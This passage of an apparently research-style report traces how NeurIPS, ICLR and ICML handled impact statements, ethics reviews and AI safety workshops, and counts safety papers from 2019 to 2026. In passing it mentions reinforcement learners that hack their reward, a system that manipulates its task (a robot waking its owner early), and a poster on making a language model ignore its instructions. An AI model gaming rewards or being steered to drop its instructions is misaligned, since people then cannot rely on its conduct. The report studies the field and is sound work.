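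Most authors complied, though about 9% of submissions lacked the section. Every accepted paper had to include one in its final version. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that 10% amounted to opting out. The shortest of these read "Not applicable", which NeurIPS allowed for highly theoretical work. A quarter of the statements in theory papers were opt-outs, compared with 2% in applications papers. The median statement was 138 words long, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

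In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year, just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on their impact statement, and the majority had spent less than two hours.

Ashurst and colleagues counted words to see whether authors admitted to harms, a method they acknowledge is crude. Synonyms of "positive" appeared in 90% of statements and synonyms of "negative" in 80%. The gap was wider between "strength" (60%) and "limitation" (37%). Most authors at least touched on something bad, but they were more willing to praise their work than to point out its limits.

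Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. Authors discussed efficiency in 30% of them, bias in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and jobs in 6%. Efficiency is mainly a technical benefit, and authors often didn't explain what society would gain from it. They mentioned who might be affected in 64% of the statements, though sometimes only by naming a field such as healthcare. They mentioned when the effects might arrive in only 10%, usually just describing them as immediate or distant. About a fifth of the statements included advice on using the work, or AI generally, safely and effectively.

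Many of the harms described in the statements were generic. One team working on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, wrote that any such method "runs the risk of being applied to military activities" and that theirs was no exception. This is true, but readers learn nothing from it about that specific paper. Other authors copied NeurIPS's suggested sentence saying that the work had no foreseeable consequences for society.

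Still, the requirement got people to write about effects on society, which most had previously left out. Nanayakkara and colleagues compare their results with those of Birhane and colleagues, who studied influential machine-learning papers and found that they very rarely discussed benefits or harms to society openly. The requirement is much less likely to have changed the research itself in 2020, because NeurIPS announced it when many projects were already well advanced, and authors mostly seem to have written their statements at the end.

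### What happened when NeurIPS relaxed the rule

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. It asked authors, among other things, whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, but they could omit this discussion without risking rejection. This created a natural experiment, in which researchers could compare authors' behaviour before and after a change that was not made for their study.

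*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found impact statements in 768 of the accepted papers, or 32.9%, by searching for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact". The year before, 90% of accepted papers had contained a real attempt at one. Most authors seem to have written about impact that year because they had to.

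The comparison is imperfect because NeurIPS made other changes at the same time. It now asked mainly about harms, and any discussion in the main text used up page space. The search could also have missed discussions that used different words. Liu and colleagues checked a dozen papers that their search had not flagged and found no discussion of societal impact. A dozen is a small sample, so as many as 22% of the unflagged papers could plausibly contain one. Even then, fewer than half of all accepted papers would have had one, and the fall would still be more than 40 percentage points.

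A third of papers included a statement even though it was optional. That is far more than before 2020, if Birhane and colleagues are right about earlier papers. Some authors may have formed a habit under the 2020 rule and others may have been responding to the checklist, but the data can't separate these explanations.

Even among authors who chose to write a statement, few did anything about the harms they described. Liu and colleagues read 231 of the statements. Authors proposed a way to reduce the harm in 26 of them and had put one into practice in only five. In one of the five, authors concerned about the energy needed to train large models offered an approximate method that needs much less computing. More often, authors attributed the danger to other people, such as malicious users or practitioners who might apply the method to the wrong problem.

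Liu and colleagues worry that this kind of writing could backfire, because authors who explain in paper after paper that the harms are outside their control may come to believe it more firmly. They can't test this with their data, but if they are right, requiring researchers to reflect could leave some feeling less responsible than before.

### What authors changed after an ethics review

Authors have more reason to take ethics seriously if a reviewer can object. Under NeurIPS's 2026 rules, reviewers and area chairs can flag a paper for a possible breach of the conference's code of ethics. A committee of ethics reviewers then comments on it, and the authors may reply. The ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, however good the science is.

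The NeurIPS code also rules out research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". This gives researchers a reason to avoid such projects even if they never reflect on them, but the word "primary" makes the rule easy to get around. A team that wants to help drones find targets could submit its work as a paper on recognising small objects from the air.

Ethics review has changed some papers. In 2020, technical reviewers flagged 13 papers with strong reviews, which then went to ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, 2021). For 2021, Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. Reviewers asked authors to add material in two-thirds of the reviews and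 to remove something in only 6%. Whenever authors replied, they were open to at least some of the suggestions. One team agreed to stop using a large image dataset that its creators had withdrawn, saying it had chosen the dataset only because an earlier paper had used it.

But authors make these concessions while the reviewers can still influence the decision. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, looked at what authors do once that influence is gone. They studied submissions to ICLR, which publishes rejected papers and their reviews. Between 2022 and 2026, ICLR reviewers ticked a box to flag 2,498 submissions for ethics review. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of 446 of those papers and checked each against the original for changes that addressed the concern.

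| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly how they discussed it | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In some of the 76 papers with real changes, authors had obtained consent from participants, removed identifying details or added safety tests. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review history for 25 of the papers. Authors often conceded points during review but left those concessions out of the next version. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview agreed, so the interviews are only illustrations. One of the three, who compared peer review to a "coin flip", had rewritten the abstract and introduction but barely changed the methods.

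The 17% isn't an estimate of the effect of ethics flags, because some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for other reasons. A comparison with similar papers that nobody flagged would show how common that is. But the study also leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag and those who fixed the problem and got their paper accepted. Ignoring a flag isn't always wrong, either. In most of the 25 histories, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and that reviewer may sometimes have been mistaken.

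### Boilerplate or a slow habit?

Critics of impact statements call them boilerplate that people write in an hour to satisfy a rule. Some also doubt that computer scientists are equipped to foresee the consequences of their work, and expect the statements to be closer to what one critic called "speculative fiction". Defenders accept many of the complaints. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) lists a lack of guidance, high opportunity costs and the biases of authors and referees among the problems, but still calls the statements a positive step towards acknowledging researchers' responsibility to society. Ashurst and colleagues argue that nobody can judge the idea on a single year in which authors had little warning and few examples to follow.

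The evidence favours the critics' view of what most authors did. The short time spent, the copied sentences and the sharp fall in 2021 are what one would expect if authors treated the statement as a form to fill in. But a minority clearly did more. Three-quarters of theory papers had a statement even though their authors could have opted out, 16% of the researchers surveyed had asked someone else for help, and OpenAI's GPT-3 team included people whose main contribution was to analyse misuse, fairness and similar issues.

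The defenders' point about time is a prediction, and NeurIPS ended the best test of it after one year. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS still requires the checklist but not a separate impact section. It tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about potential harms. This gives authors one less reason to hide problems, but the penalty for skipping the subject is very small.

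ICML went the other way and still requires impact statements in main-track papers, outside the eight-page limit, exempting only position papers. If reflection does become a habit, ICML authors should be writing more specific statements now than they did a few years ago, and a team could check this with the methods that Nanayakkara and colleagues used in 2021. ICLR reviewers flagged 107 papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, no doubt partly because the conference grew. Nishi and colleagues pool the years when they report how authors responded, and the pooled figure gives little sign that the habit is well established. Sorting the 446 papers by year would show whether authors have become more willing to change their methods.

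Conferences could also make carelessness riskier for authors. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that conferences on language processing would start publishing authors' completed checklists with their papers. Authors who give misleading answers already risk rejection without review. Publishing the checklists should work best for factual questions, such as how a team collected its data, because a reader can catch a false answer more easily than a thoughtless paragraph about society.

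Nishi and colleagues would go further and require authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about earlier ethics flags and how they responded. Authors could then no longer escape an objection by resubmitting the paper to people who hadn't heard it. They also propose a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change their data collection and experimental design. If conferences tried the early submission with a random half of volunteers, they could directly measure whether reflection changes the research as well as the paper, which nobody did with the 2020 requirement.

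## How did safety workshops at machine-learning conferences begin and grow?

Safety workshops began when a few researchers who wanted to discuss the subject asked the conferences for a room, whereas impact statements began as a requirement NeurIPS set for authors.

One of the first safety workshops was Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, held at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. In the call for papers, *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had performed well in the past would keep doing so on new or even hostile inputs. He then announced another edition for 9 December at NIPS (renamed NeurIPS in 2018) in Barcelona. Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, organised the Barcelona workshop with his colleague Percy Liang, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley, Adrian Weller of Cambridge and David Duvenaud of Toronto. The Centre for the Study of Existential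 Risk (CSER) in Cambridge co-sponsored it and counted 29 papers.

The NeurIPS workshop *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* presented its subject as engineering, so researchers who found talk of superintelligence embarrassing could still attend. Its abstract mentioned self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants, and listed four topics: robustness to attacks and changed conditions, awareness of when a model might be wrong, adaptation to new situations, and monitoring by humans. The organisers also asked how to build autonomous systems safely on a scale where humans can't realistically monitor them, a concern that extends well beyond surgical robots. The Future of Life Institute noted afterwards that the workshop had covered long-term problems, while two other meetings at the conference kept to near-term ones.

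*Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* returned to ICML in 2017 and kept every topic except monitoring. That December, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and Duvenaud joined David Krueger and Anca Dragan to run a NIPS workshop called *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that an AI system has to be aligned with the objectives of the people it affects, and that misaligned incentives, a familiar problem among humans, would cause problems in machines too. They pointed to reinforcement learning systems that "hack" their reward, scoring well without doing what their designers wanted. They asked for work on learning complicated human preferences, engineering reliable systems, and coping with the limited rationality of both AI systems and their users.

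Steinhardt and Liang were also among the six organisers of a workshop on machine learning and computer security that NeurIPS (2017) hosted the day before. A few people supplied much of the programme. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, wrote in *Deep Safety* (Krakovna, 2018) that her impression was that near-term safety was "now mainstream" and long-term safety was slowly becoming so. She was not a neutral observer, but the papers at a workshop she helped to organise in 2019 fit her description quite well.

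### Safe ML at ICLR in 2019

One of the main goals of the Safe ML workshop at ICLR was to bring together researchers working on near-term and long-term safety. The organisers sorted both groups' problems under the same three headings (Krakovna, 2019, *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*).

| Area | Meaning | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defining the purpose of the system | Reward hacking, side effects, preference learning, fairness |
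| Robustness | Designing the system to withstand disturbances | Adaptation, verification, worst-case robustness, safe exploration |
| Assurance | Monitoring and controlling what the system does | Interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility |

Under this scheme, research on biased lending software and research on a superintelligence with the wrong goal both count as specification work, because in both cases the designers failed to write down what they wanted. Each area had one invited talk and one contributed talk.

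About 100 people came. Of the 35 accepted papers, 30 were on near-term safety and five on long-term safety or value alignment. Fourteen of the near-term papers were about adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model fail. Krakovna explains that half of the near-term submissions were on that subject, so the organisers' balanced scheme didn't produce a balanced set of papers.

The five long-term papers covered varied topics. Krueger and his co-authors showed that some learning systems have an incentive to change their task rather than get better at it. Krakovna illustrates this with a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee, and wakes the owner early to make the prediction easier. Another paper, by Clark and Hadfield, proposed making AI developers buy regulatory services from a private market under government oversight.

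The panellists agreed that better interpretability would help with every safety problem. They also linked adversarial examples to alignment, since a system that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for the reward function. The discussion included a caution that near-term and long-term problems can look alike while their solutions don't transfer. If that is right, a workshop with 30 near-term papers may contribute less to long-term safety than its title suggests.

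Broader AI conferences hosted related workshops. *AI, Ethics, and Society, Papers from the 2017 AAAI Workshop* (Walsh, 2017) collects papers from a workshop in San Francisco at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *Accepted Workshops* (IJCAI, 2022) lists the second edition of a workshop on the "adverse impacts and collateral effects" of AI at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Both workshops are about harm from AI, though neither has "safety" or "alignment" in its title.

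### A workshop with $100,000 in prizes

By 2022 the organisers were willing to discuss extinction openly. In *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, Hendrycks, Krakovna and colleagues set out a NeurIPS programme on robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", meaning the use of machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks and bad decisions by public servants. Steinhardt again helped organise the workshop, with Dawn Song and Nicholas Carlini. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*, Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022) scheduled it for 9 December, the day for online workshops.

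*NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022) announced $100,000 in prizes. Half was for the best papers, and half was for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. To the organisers' knowledge, the workshop was the first at a top machine-learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss such risks.

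The second prize was for analyses similar to the impact statements NeurIPS had required in 2020, but writing one was voluntary and could win money. The organisers also set a higher standard by requiring each analysis to engage with existing arguments about existential risk or with strategies for reducing it. The prize rewarded the analysis, though, which an author could write well even after finishing the project.

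The programme lists about 130 posters, compared with 29 papers in 2016 and 35 in 2019, probably in part because the workshop was online. More than 25 of the poster titles contain a form of "adversarial" and five contain a form of "alignment", so attacks on models were still a big part of the field. Several of the other posters dealt with chatbots, which most people had only just heard of. One described how to make a language model ignore its instructions. Another found that a short debate between two sides did not help people answer hard reading questions, which counted against proposals to supervise AI through debate.

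Outside organisations were involved in these meetings from early on. CSER was a co-sponsor in 2016, and CAIS's *Field Building* lists the 2022 workshop among the Center for AI Safety's own projects, along with a contest at the same conference to detect hidden functions in neural networks. A conference gives workshop organisers little beyond a room and, according to NeurIPS (2025), a number of free registrations, so a subject with donors has an advantage. Donors can't buy a place on the programme, but they can pay for speakers and prizes that make a proposal more attractive.

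### More specialised series

The general safety workshop did not return to NeurIPS in 2023, although that was the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023) lists 58 workshops, none with "safety" or "alignment" in its title. Later safety workshops were mostly narrower.

The mechanistic interpretability workshop has drawn some of the largest crowds. It started at ICML in 2024, moved to NeurIPS in 2025, where more than 600 people attended, and returned to ICML in 2026. NeurIPS lists 12 organisers for the 2025 workshop, which is more than the eight the conference now allows. For 2026, the organisers planned a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. They give both safety and scientific curiosity as reasons to understand neural networks, so high attendance doesn't necessarily reflect interest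 in safety.

Technical AI governance covers the tools that rules on AI would need, such as tests, safeguards and controls on who can use a model. Its workshop began at ICML in 2025. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei justified a repeat in 2026 by saying that the field had no consistent venue of its own. NeurIPS's record supports their claim, since it hosted a workshop on "regulatable" machine learning in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but that workshop is not among the 102 that NeurIPS (2026) announced.

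Pluralistic alignment starts from the fact that people disagree about values, so a model that suits the average user may suit many people badly. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists the first workshop on the subject, and ICML hosted the second in 2026. The organisers invited political philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists, and looked to existing methods of governance and consensus-building for ways to handle conflicts between values.

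Workshops on agent safety have grown fastest. An agent is an AI system that acts on its own, for example by operating a web browser, and its mistakes can be harder to undo than a chatbot's bad answer. *Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first edition, at ICLR 2026, received 235 submissions and was expected to draw over 800 people. That is about eight times as many submissions as the Barcelona workshop had papers. The second took place at ICML in July, and NeurIPS accepted a third for December. The call for papers is broad, though, and covers agents' factual errors, training and infrastructure as well as their safety, security and governance.

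### Counting the titles

Following the best-known safety workshops can overstate their growth, because the conferences were growing too. Counting workshop titles in the official programmes gives a fairer picture, if the counting rules are clear.

- **Narrow rule:** the title contains "safety", "alignment" or a related form such as "safe" or "aligned", and the word concerns AI.
- **Broad rule:** the title meets the narrow rule, or names the interpretability, trustworthiness, security or governance of AI. Explainability counts as interpretability, attacks on models count as security, and regulation counts as governance.

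Privacy, fairness and robustness do not count on their own under either rule. The table covers five NeurIPS programmes and one each from ICLR and ICML. The NeurIPS programmes start with the one published in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Workshops* (Goldenberg, Nakashole and colleagues, 2021).

| Programme | Accepted workshops | Share of proposals accepted | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
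| NeurIPS 2021 | 60 of 131 | 46% | 1 (1.7%) | 2 (3.3%) |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 63 of 106 | 59% | 1 (1.7%) | 4 (6.8%) |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 58 of 167 | 35% | 0 (0%) | 4 (6.9%) |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 56 of 204 | 27% | 3 (5.4%) | 9 (16.1%) |
| ICLR 2025 | 40 of 122 | 33% | 1 (2.5%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| ICML 2026 | 44 of 247 | 18% | 3 (6.8%) | 9 (20.5%) |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 102 of 454 | 22% | 4 (3.9%) | 14 (13.7%) |

The 2022 shares are based on 59 workshop titles. Sedghi and colleagues say they accepted 63 workshops, but they list 60 and mark one as cancelled.

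Safety, broadly defined, takes up more of the NeurIPS programme than it used to. Under the broad definition, 10 of 177 titles (5.6%) counted as safety from 2021 to 2023, compared with 23 of 158 (14.6%) in 2024 and 2026 combined, a rise unlikely to be due to chance. Under the narrow definition, the count rose from 2 to 7 between the same periods, but that increase could be chance.

The number of broadly safety-related workshops at NeurIPS rose from 9 in 2024 to 14 in 2026, but their share of all workshops fell because the total grew by 46. At the 2024 share, there would have been about 16 such workshops in 2026. A difference of two is too small to treat as a real decline, but the rise from 9 to 14 reflects the growth of NeurIPS more than the growth of safety.

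These counts are so small that judgement calls change them a lot. The narrow count for NeurIPS 2026 includes workshops on child safety and "personalized, aligned, long-term memory". A stricter reader might drop both, which would halve the count. Counting only titles with the exact words "safety" or "alignment" would cut the 2024 count from three to one, because two titles used "safe" instead. The ICLR 2025 count excludes a workshop on "representational alignment", which is about whether different systems represent the world in similar ways. A keyword search for "alignment" would include it and double ICLR's total.

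The broad rule also produces some odd results. It includes a NeurIPS 2026 workshop on AI in healthcare because the subtitle mentions "clinical trust", but excludes a 2023 workshop on socially responsible language models, whose subject is closer to preventing harm.

### ICML 2026, title by title

The abstracts of the ICML 2026 workshops can be used to check how well titles identify safety workshops. Neu and Paquette announced 44 workshops but listed only 43. The official programme lists all 44, including the missing one, Game Theory in Nature, which is about what machine-learning researchers can learn from microbes and animal societies. It isn't a safety workshop under any plausible rule, so its omission doesn't affect the counts.

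Twelve of the 44 either have a qualifying title or mention the safety or alignment of AI in their abstract.

| Workshop (titles shortened) | Title qualifies under | Abstract mentions AI safety or alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond | Narrow rule | Yes |
| Pluralistic Alignment | Narrow rule | Yes |
| Compositional Learning: Safety, Interpretability, and Agents | Narrow rule | No |
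| Mechanistic Interpretability | Broad rule | Yes |
| Trustworthy AI for Good | Broad rule | Yes |
| Technical AI Governance Research | Broad rule | No |
| Philosophy Meets Machine Learning: What Counts as Trustworthy? | Broad rule | No |
| Impact of Memorization on Trustworthy Foundation Models | Broad rule | No |
| From Frames to Stories: Trustworthy Long-Horizon Video Generation | Broad rule | No |
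| Epistemic Intelligence in Machine Learning | Neither | Yes |
| RL from World Feedback | Neither | Yes |
| Generative and Agentic AI for Biology | Neither | Yes |

The number of ICML workshops about safety depends on the counting rule. It is 2 if both the title and the abstract must be about safety or alignment, 3 counting titles under the narrow rule, 7 counting abstracts, 9 counting titles under the broad rule, and 12 counting everything in the table. These counts range from 4.5% to 27.3% of the programme, so there are defensible rules that roughly support saying either a tenth or a quarter of the workshops are about safety.

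Some of the entries are hard to defend. Compositional Learning is about how systems build complex ideas from simple ones, and the word "safety" appears in its title but not in its abstract. The video workshop uses "trustworthy" mainly for tests of whether characters and scenes stay consistent over several minutes. But the table omits Failure Modes in Agentic AI, whose organisers wanted researchers to reproduce, diagnose and repair agents' failures, which is surely closer to safety than consistent video is.

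The count would be better if two people read every abstract and classified the workshops independently. This would take a few hours for one conference, but it would be harder for older programmes with less detailed abstracts.

### What the workshop chairs let through

Some of the biggest jumps in the number of workshops happened because conferences had room for more. ICLR accepted 20 workshops in 2024 and 40 in 2025, while proposals rose by only 18%, from 103 to 122. *Workshops at ICLR 2025* (Sui, Alquier and colleagues, 2025) attributes the increase to a second day of workshops. NeurIPS found room for 102 workshops in 2026 by spreading them across Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. In 2021, when NeurIPS met online, it was limited by how many events it could live-stream at once.

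Workshop proposals have increased much faster than the space available for workshops. NeurIPS received 106 proposals in 2022 and 454 valid ones in 2026, and ICML's total rose from about 150 to 247 in one year.

Chairs have to limit the number of workshops on popular topics, and those topics change from year to year. Goldenberg and colleagues received many strong proposals on federated learning, which trains models on data that stays with its owners. Sedghi and colleagues received many on reinforcement learning, and in 2023 and 2024 the excess proposals were on large language models. Salim and colleagues say explicitly that they could not accept all the strong ones.

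Agents were the most crowded subject among workshop proposals for ICML 2026. At least 60 proposals had some variation of "agentic AI" in the title, and many overlapped in their aims and even their invited speakers. Neu and Paquette grouped similar proposals, compared them side by side and accepted only a handful. Eight of the 44 accepted titles mention agents or use the word "agentic". Even if all eight came from those 60 or more proposals, at most 13% of them were accepted, compared with about 18% of proposals overall. A group that wanted to run a workshop on agent safety therefore had many competitors, including people who only wanted to make agents work better.

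Other rules probably matter more to a small field than to a large one. ICLR's chairs tried to avoid having the same speakers and organisers at several workshops, and NeurIPS now limits each person to two proposals. Steinhardt helped run two safety-related workshops at the 2017 conference, which would have put him at that limit even if none of his proposals had been rejected. Established workshop series can't count on returning either. Lin and colleagues list relying too heavily on past success as a common fault in proposals, and ICML's chairs sometimes let a new group run a workshop on an old group's subject.

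None of the announcements lists the rejected proposals, so outsiders can't tell whether safety proposals are accepted more or less often than others. If chairs published the number of proposals on each subject, outsiders could separate researchers' interest in safety from the chairs' willingness to accept workshops on it.

Some organisers no longer depend on the chairs to accept their workshops. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, runs its own Alignment Workshop close to the big conferences, when many of the people it wants to attend are already in town. FAR.AI's *Events* lists one in San Diego on 1 and 2 December 2025, just before NeurIPS, and one in Seoul on 6 July 2026, the day before ICML's main conference opened there. Earlier ones took place in Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans, San Francisco and London. FAR.AI doesn't have to compete with 200 other proposals, and it can devote the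 whole meeting to risks from very advanced AI without broadening the subject for a general audience. Dragan, who helped organise Aligned AI in 2017 and now directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, says that the series "is becoming my go-to event in alignment". The table above omits these meetings because they don't appear in the conferences' programmes.

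## Have the workshops changed what researchers work on?

If safety workshops changed what researchers work on, the change should be visible in the conferences' main tracks, because careers depend on main-track papers. Safety papers have multiplied there, but most of the growth came in a short period after chatbots became popular, and there is little evidence that workshops caused much of it.

### Counting safety papers

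A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class is fairly narrow and covers the risks of highly capable systems, including misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its designers didn't intend.

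| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which takes place in December, but ICLR and ICML together accepted more safety papers in 2026 than all three conferences did in 2025.

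The share rose most between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. Growth in conference size explains little of the increase in safety papers. If the share had stayed at its 2023 level, the conferences would have accepted about 136 safety papers in 2024 instead of 370.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is the largest subfield, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. The next largest are alignment training, which teaches models to behave as people want (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its flaws (286). These four subfields make up 73% of the safety papers.

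Some subjects that safety researchers often discuss barely appear among the classified papers. Nine papers are on control, which means limiting the damage a misaligned system could do, and five are on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them. Three are on biological risks and two are on the welfare of AI systems. These numbers understate how much safety work exists, because researchers publish much of it as preprints, blog posts or workshop papers.

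### How the definition changes the total

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found nearly the same trend. Safety's share of papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, with the same jump between 2023 (1.5%) and 2024 (4.0%).

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Silva's ten conferences include the same three, the four classes are almost identical, and both counts used DeepSeek models as classifiers. Any consistent mistake by DeepSeek would probably distort both counts. Silva checked a sample with Gemma, a model from a different family, and the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics in 98% of cases. A human reviewed 30 disagreements and sided with Gemma in 18, each time because DeepSeek had kept a paper it should have dropped. Silva's second, stricter pass then removed 31% of the papers that DeepSeek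 had first kept as safety.

The subfield counts are less reliable than the totals. Control, dangerous-capability tests, biological risks and scheming (an AI system deceiving people to pursue its own goals) account for 101 papers, or 4.3%, in the three-conference classification. Silva found 28, or 1.3%. The two counts cover different years and conferences, but a threefold gap suggests that the classifiers also defined the subfields differently.

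Broader definitions of safety make a much bigger difference. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller searched for keywords, had a language model check the results, and counted robustness and explainability as safety. Silva found 1,882 of their safety papers in her own data. Only 27% of these were safety papers by the narrower definition, while 31% were about reliability and 32% were general machine learning.

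*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, found about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or around 2% of all AI research. The three-conference classification found 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023. ETO's total is much larger partly because it covers English-language AI research in general and partly because it defines safety research broadly. Its definition is work on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions, including work on undesired bias, explainability and robustness.

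Safety research grew under both definitions. ETO's count roughly quadrupled in five years, while the narrow count rose elevenfold in four, even before the jump in 2024. An explanation of the rise therefore has to account for work on highly capable models in particular.

### What drove the leap?

The timing makes it less likely that workshops were the main cause. Researchers had been running safety workshops since 2016, yet only 1% of main-track papers were about safety in 2022. Workshops could have a slow effect, since a student who attended one in 2017 might be supervising students by 2024, but that would more likely produce a gradual rise than a near-tripling in one year.

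The timing of the 2022 NeurIPS workshop, which offered $100,000 in prizes, fits the leap better, but its effect is hard to measure because OpenAI had released ChatGPT nine days earlier. The share of NeurIPS workshops about safety, broadly defined, jumped in 2024, the same year as the share of safety papers. We would expect this if the same surge of interest produced both.

The availability of chatbots explains the subjects of the new papers well. Silva found that interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical subfield, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, because it grew only from six papers to about eight while the total grew from 34 to 1,282. Most of the growth was in subjects where a chatbot gives researchers something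 to experiment on. If researchers had simply become more worried about AI, some would presumably have written more theory.

Research on large language models was also growing quickly overall, with the number of articles rising by 886% between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, assumes, but does not show, that part of the field's growth since 2016 came from the spread of deep learning.

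Chatbots also changed what counts as safety. Silva's rules class a paper on fooling a large language model as safety research, but one on fooling an image classifier as reliability research. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2019 and chatbots in 2024 would be newly counted as a safety researcher without having changed interests much. Nobody has measured how much of the rise comes from researchers who made this kind of switch, though one could estimate it by classifying the earlier papers of everyone who wrote a safety paper in 2024.

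### Funding and hiring

The three-conference classification also includes a search of the safety papers' full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, not counting 45 papers whose texts the search could not retrieve. Linked papers increased by 145 and unlinked papers by 800, so most of the growth came from people with no visible tie to the organisations on the list.

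There is good evidence that direct funding and employment were not the main cause. Open Philanthropy, the most common philanthropic funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers across all years. The next most common, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten. Google DeepMind staff co-wrote 107 safety papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Together, these companies' papers make up at most 10% of the total.

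The fall from 56% to 16% is imprecise because there were only nine papers in 2019, so the underlying share that year could plausibly have been anywhere from 21% to 86%. The search also missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, and a fixed list may leave out newer organisations, but neither problem is likely to have hidden hundreds of papers.

But money and jobs can influence people who never receive either. A doctoral student might choose interpretability because Anthropic hires people who know it, and the student's paper wouldn't show this. Similarly, a professor who became interested in safety at a workshop would appear in the data as an unlinked author, as would one who became interested by using ChatGPT. The growth outside the safety organisations is therefore consistent with the workshops having worked, but it isn't evidence that they did.

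Co-authorship is a more specific test, because some workshops aimed to bring separate groups together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations between 2020 and 2025 were within either safety or ethics, and that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. Workshops may have introduced people to each other, but few seem to have gone on to write papers with someone from the other field.

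### What happens to people after a workshop?

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows workshop attendees or the papers they presented into later work, or to have surveyed attendees about their research priorities before and after. A cost-effectiveness model built for the Center for AI Safety estimates the benefit of the 2022 NeurIPS workshop in years of research, but that estimate depends on how much a workshop changes people's work, which nobody appears to have measured.

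Counting the workshop papers that later reach a main track wouldn't be enough to show whether workshops changed what researchers work on. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026 welcomed papers that ICML's main conference had already accepted and papers under review at NeurIPS. Researchers had chosen the subjects of these papers, and usually finished the work, before the workshop took place.

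Workshops also attract researchers who already work on safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, had six papers from its governance team in one ICML 2026 workshop, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The papers covered subjects such as how states could verify limits on AI research, and one won a best paper award. The workshop gave MIRI's researchers an audience and probably some useful criticism, but it is unlikely to have changed what they work on. Workshop papers like these are also not included in main-track counts.

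### Comparing winners with near misses

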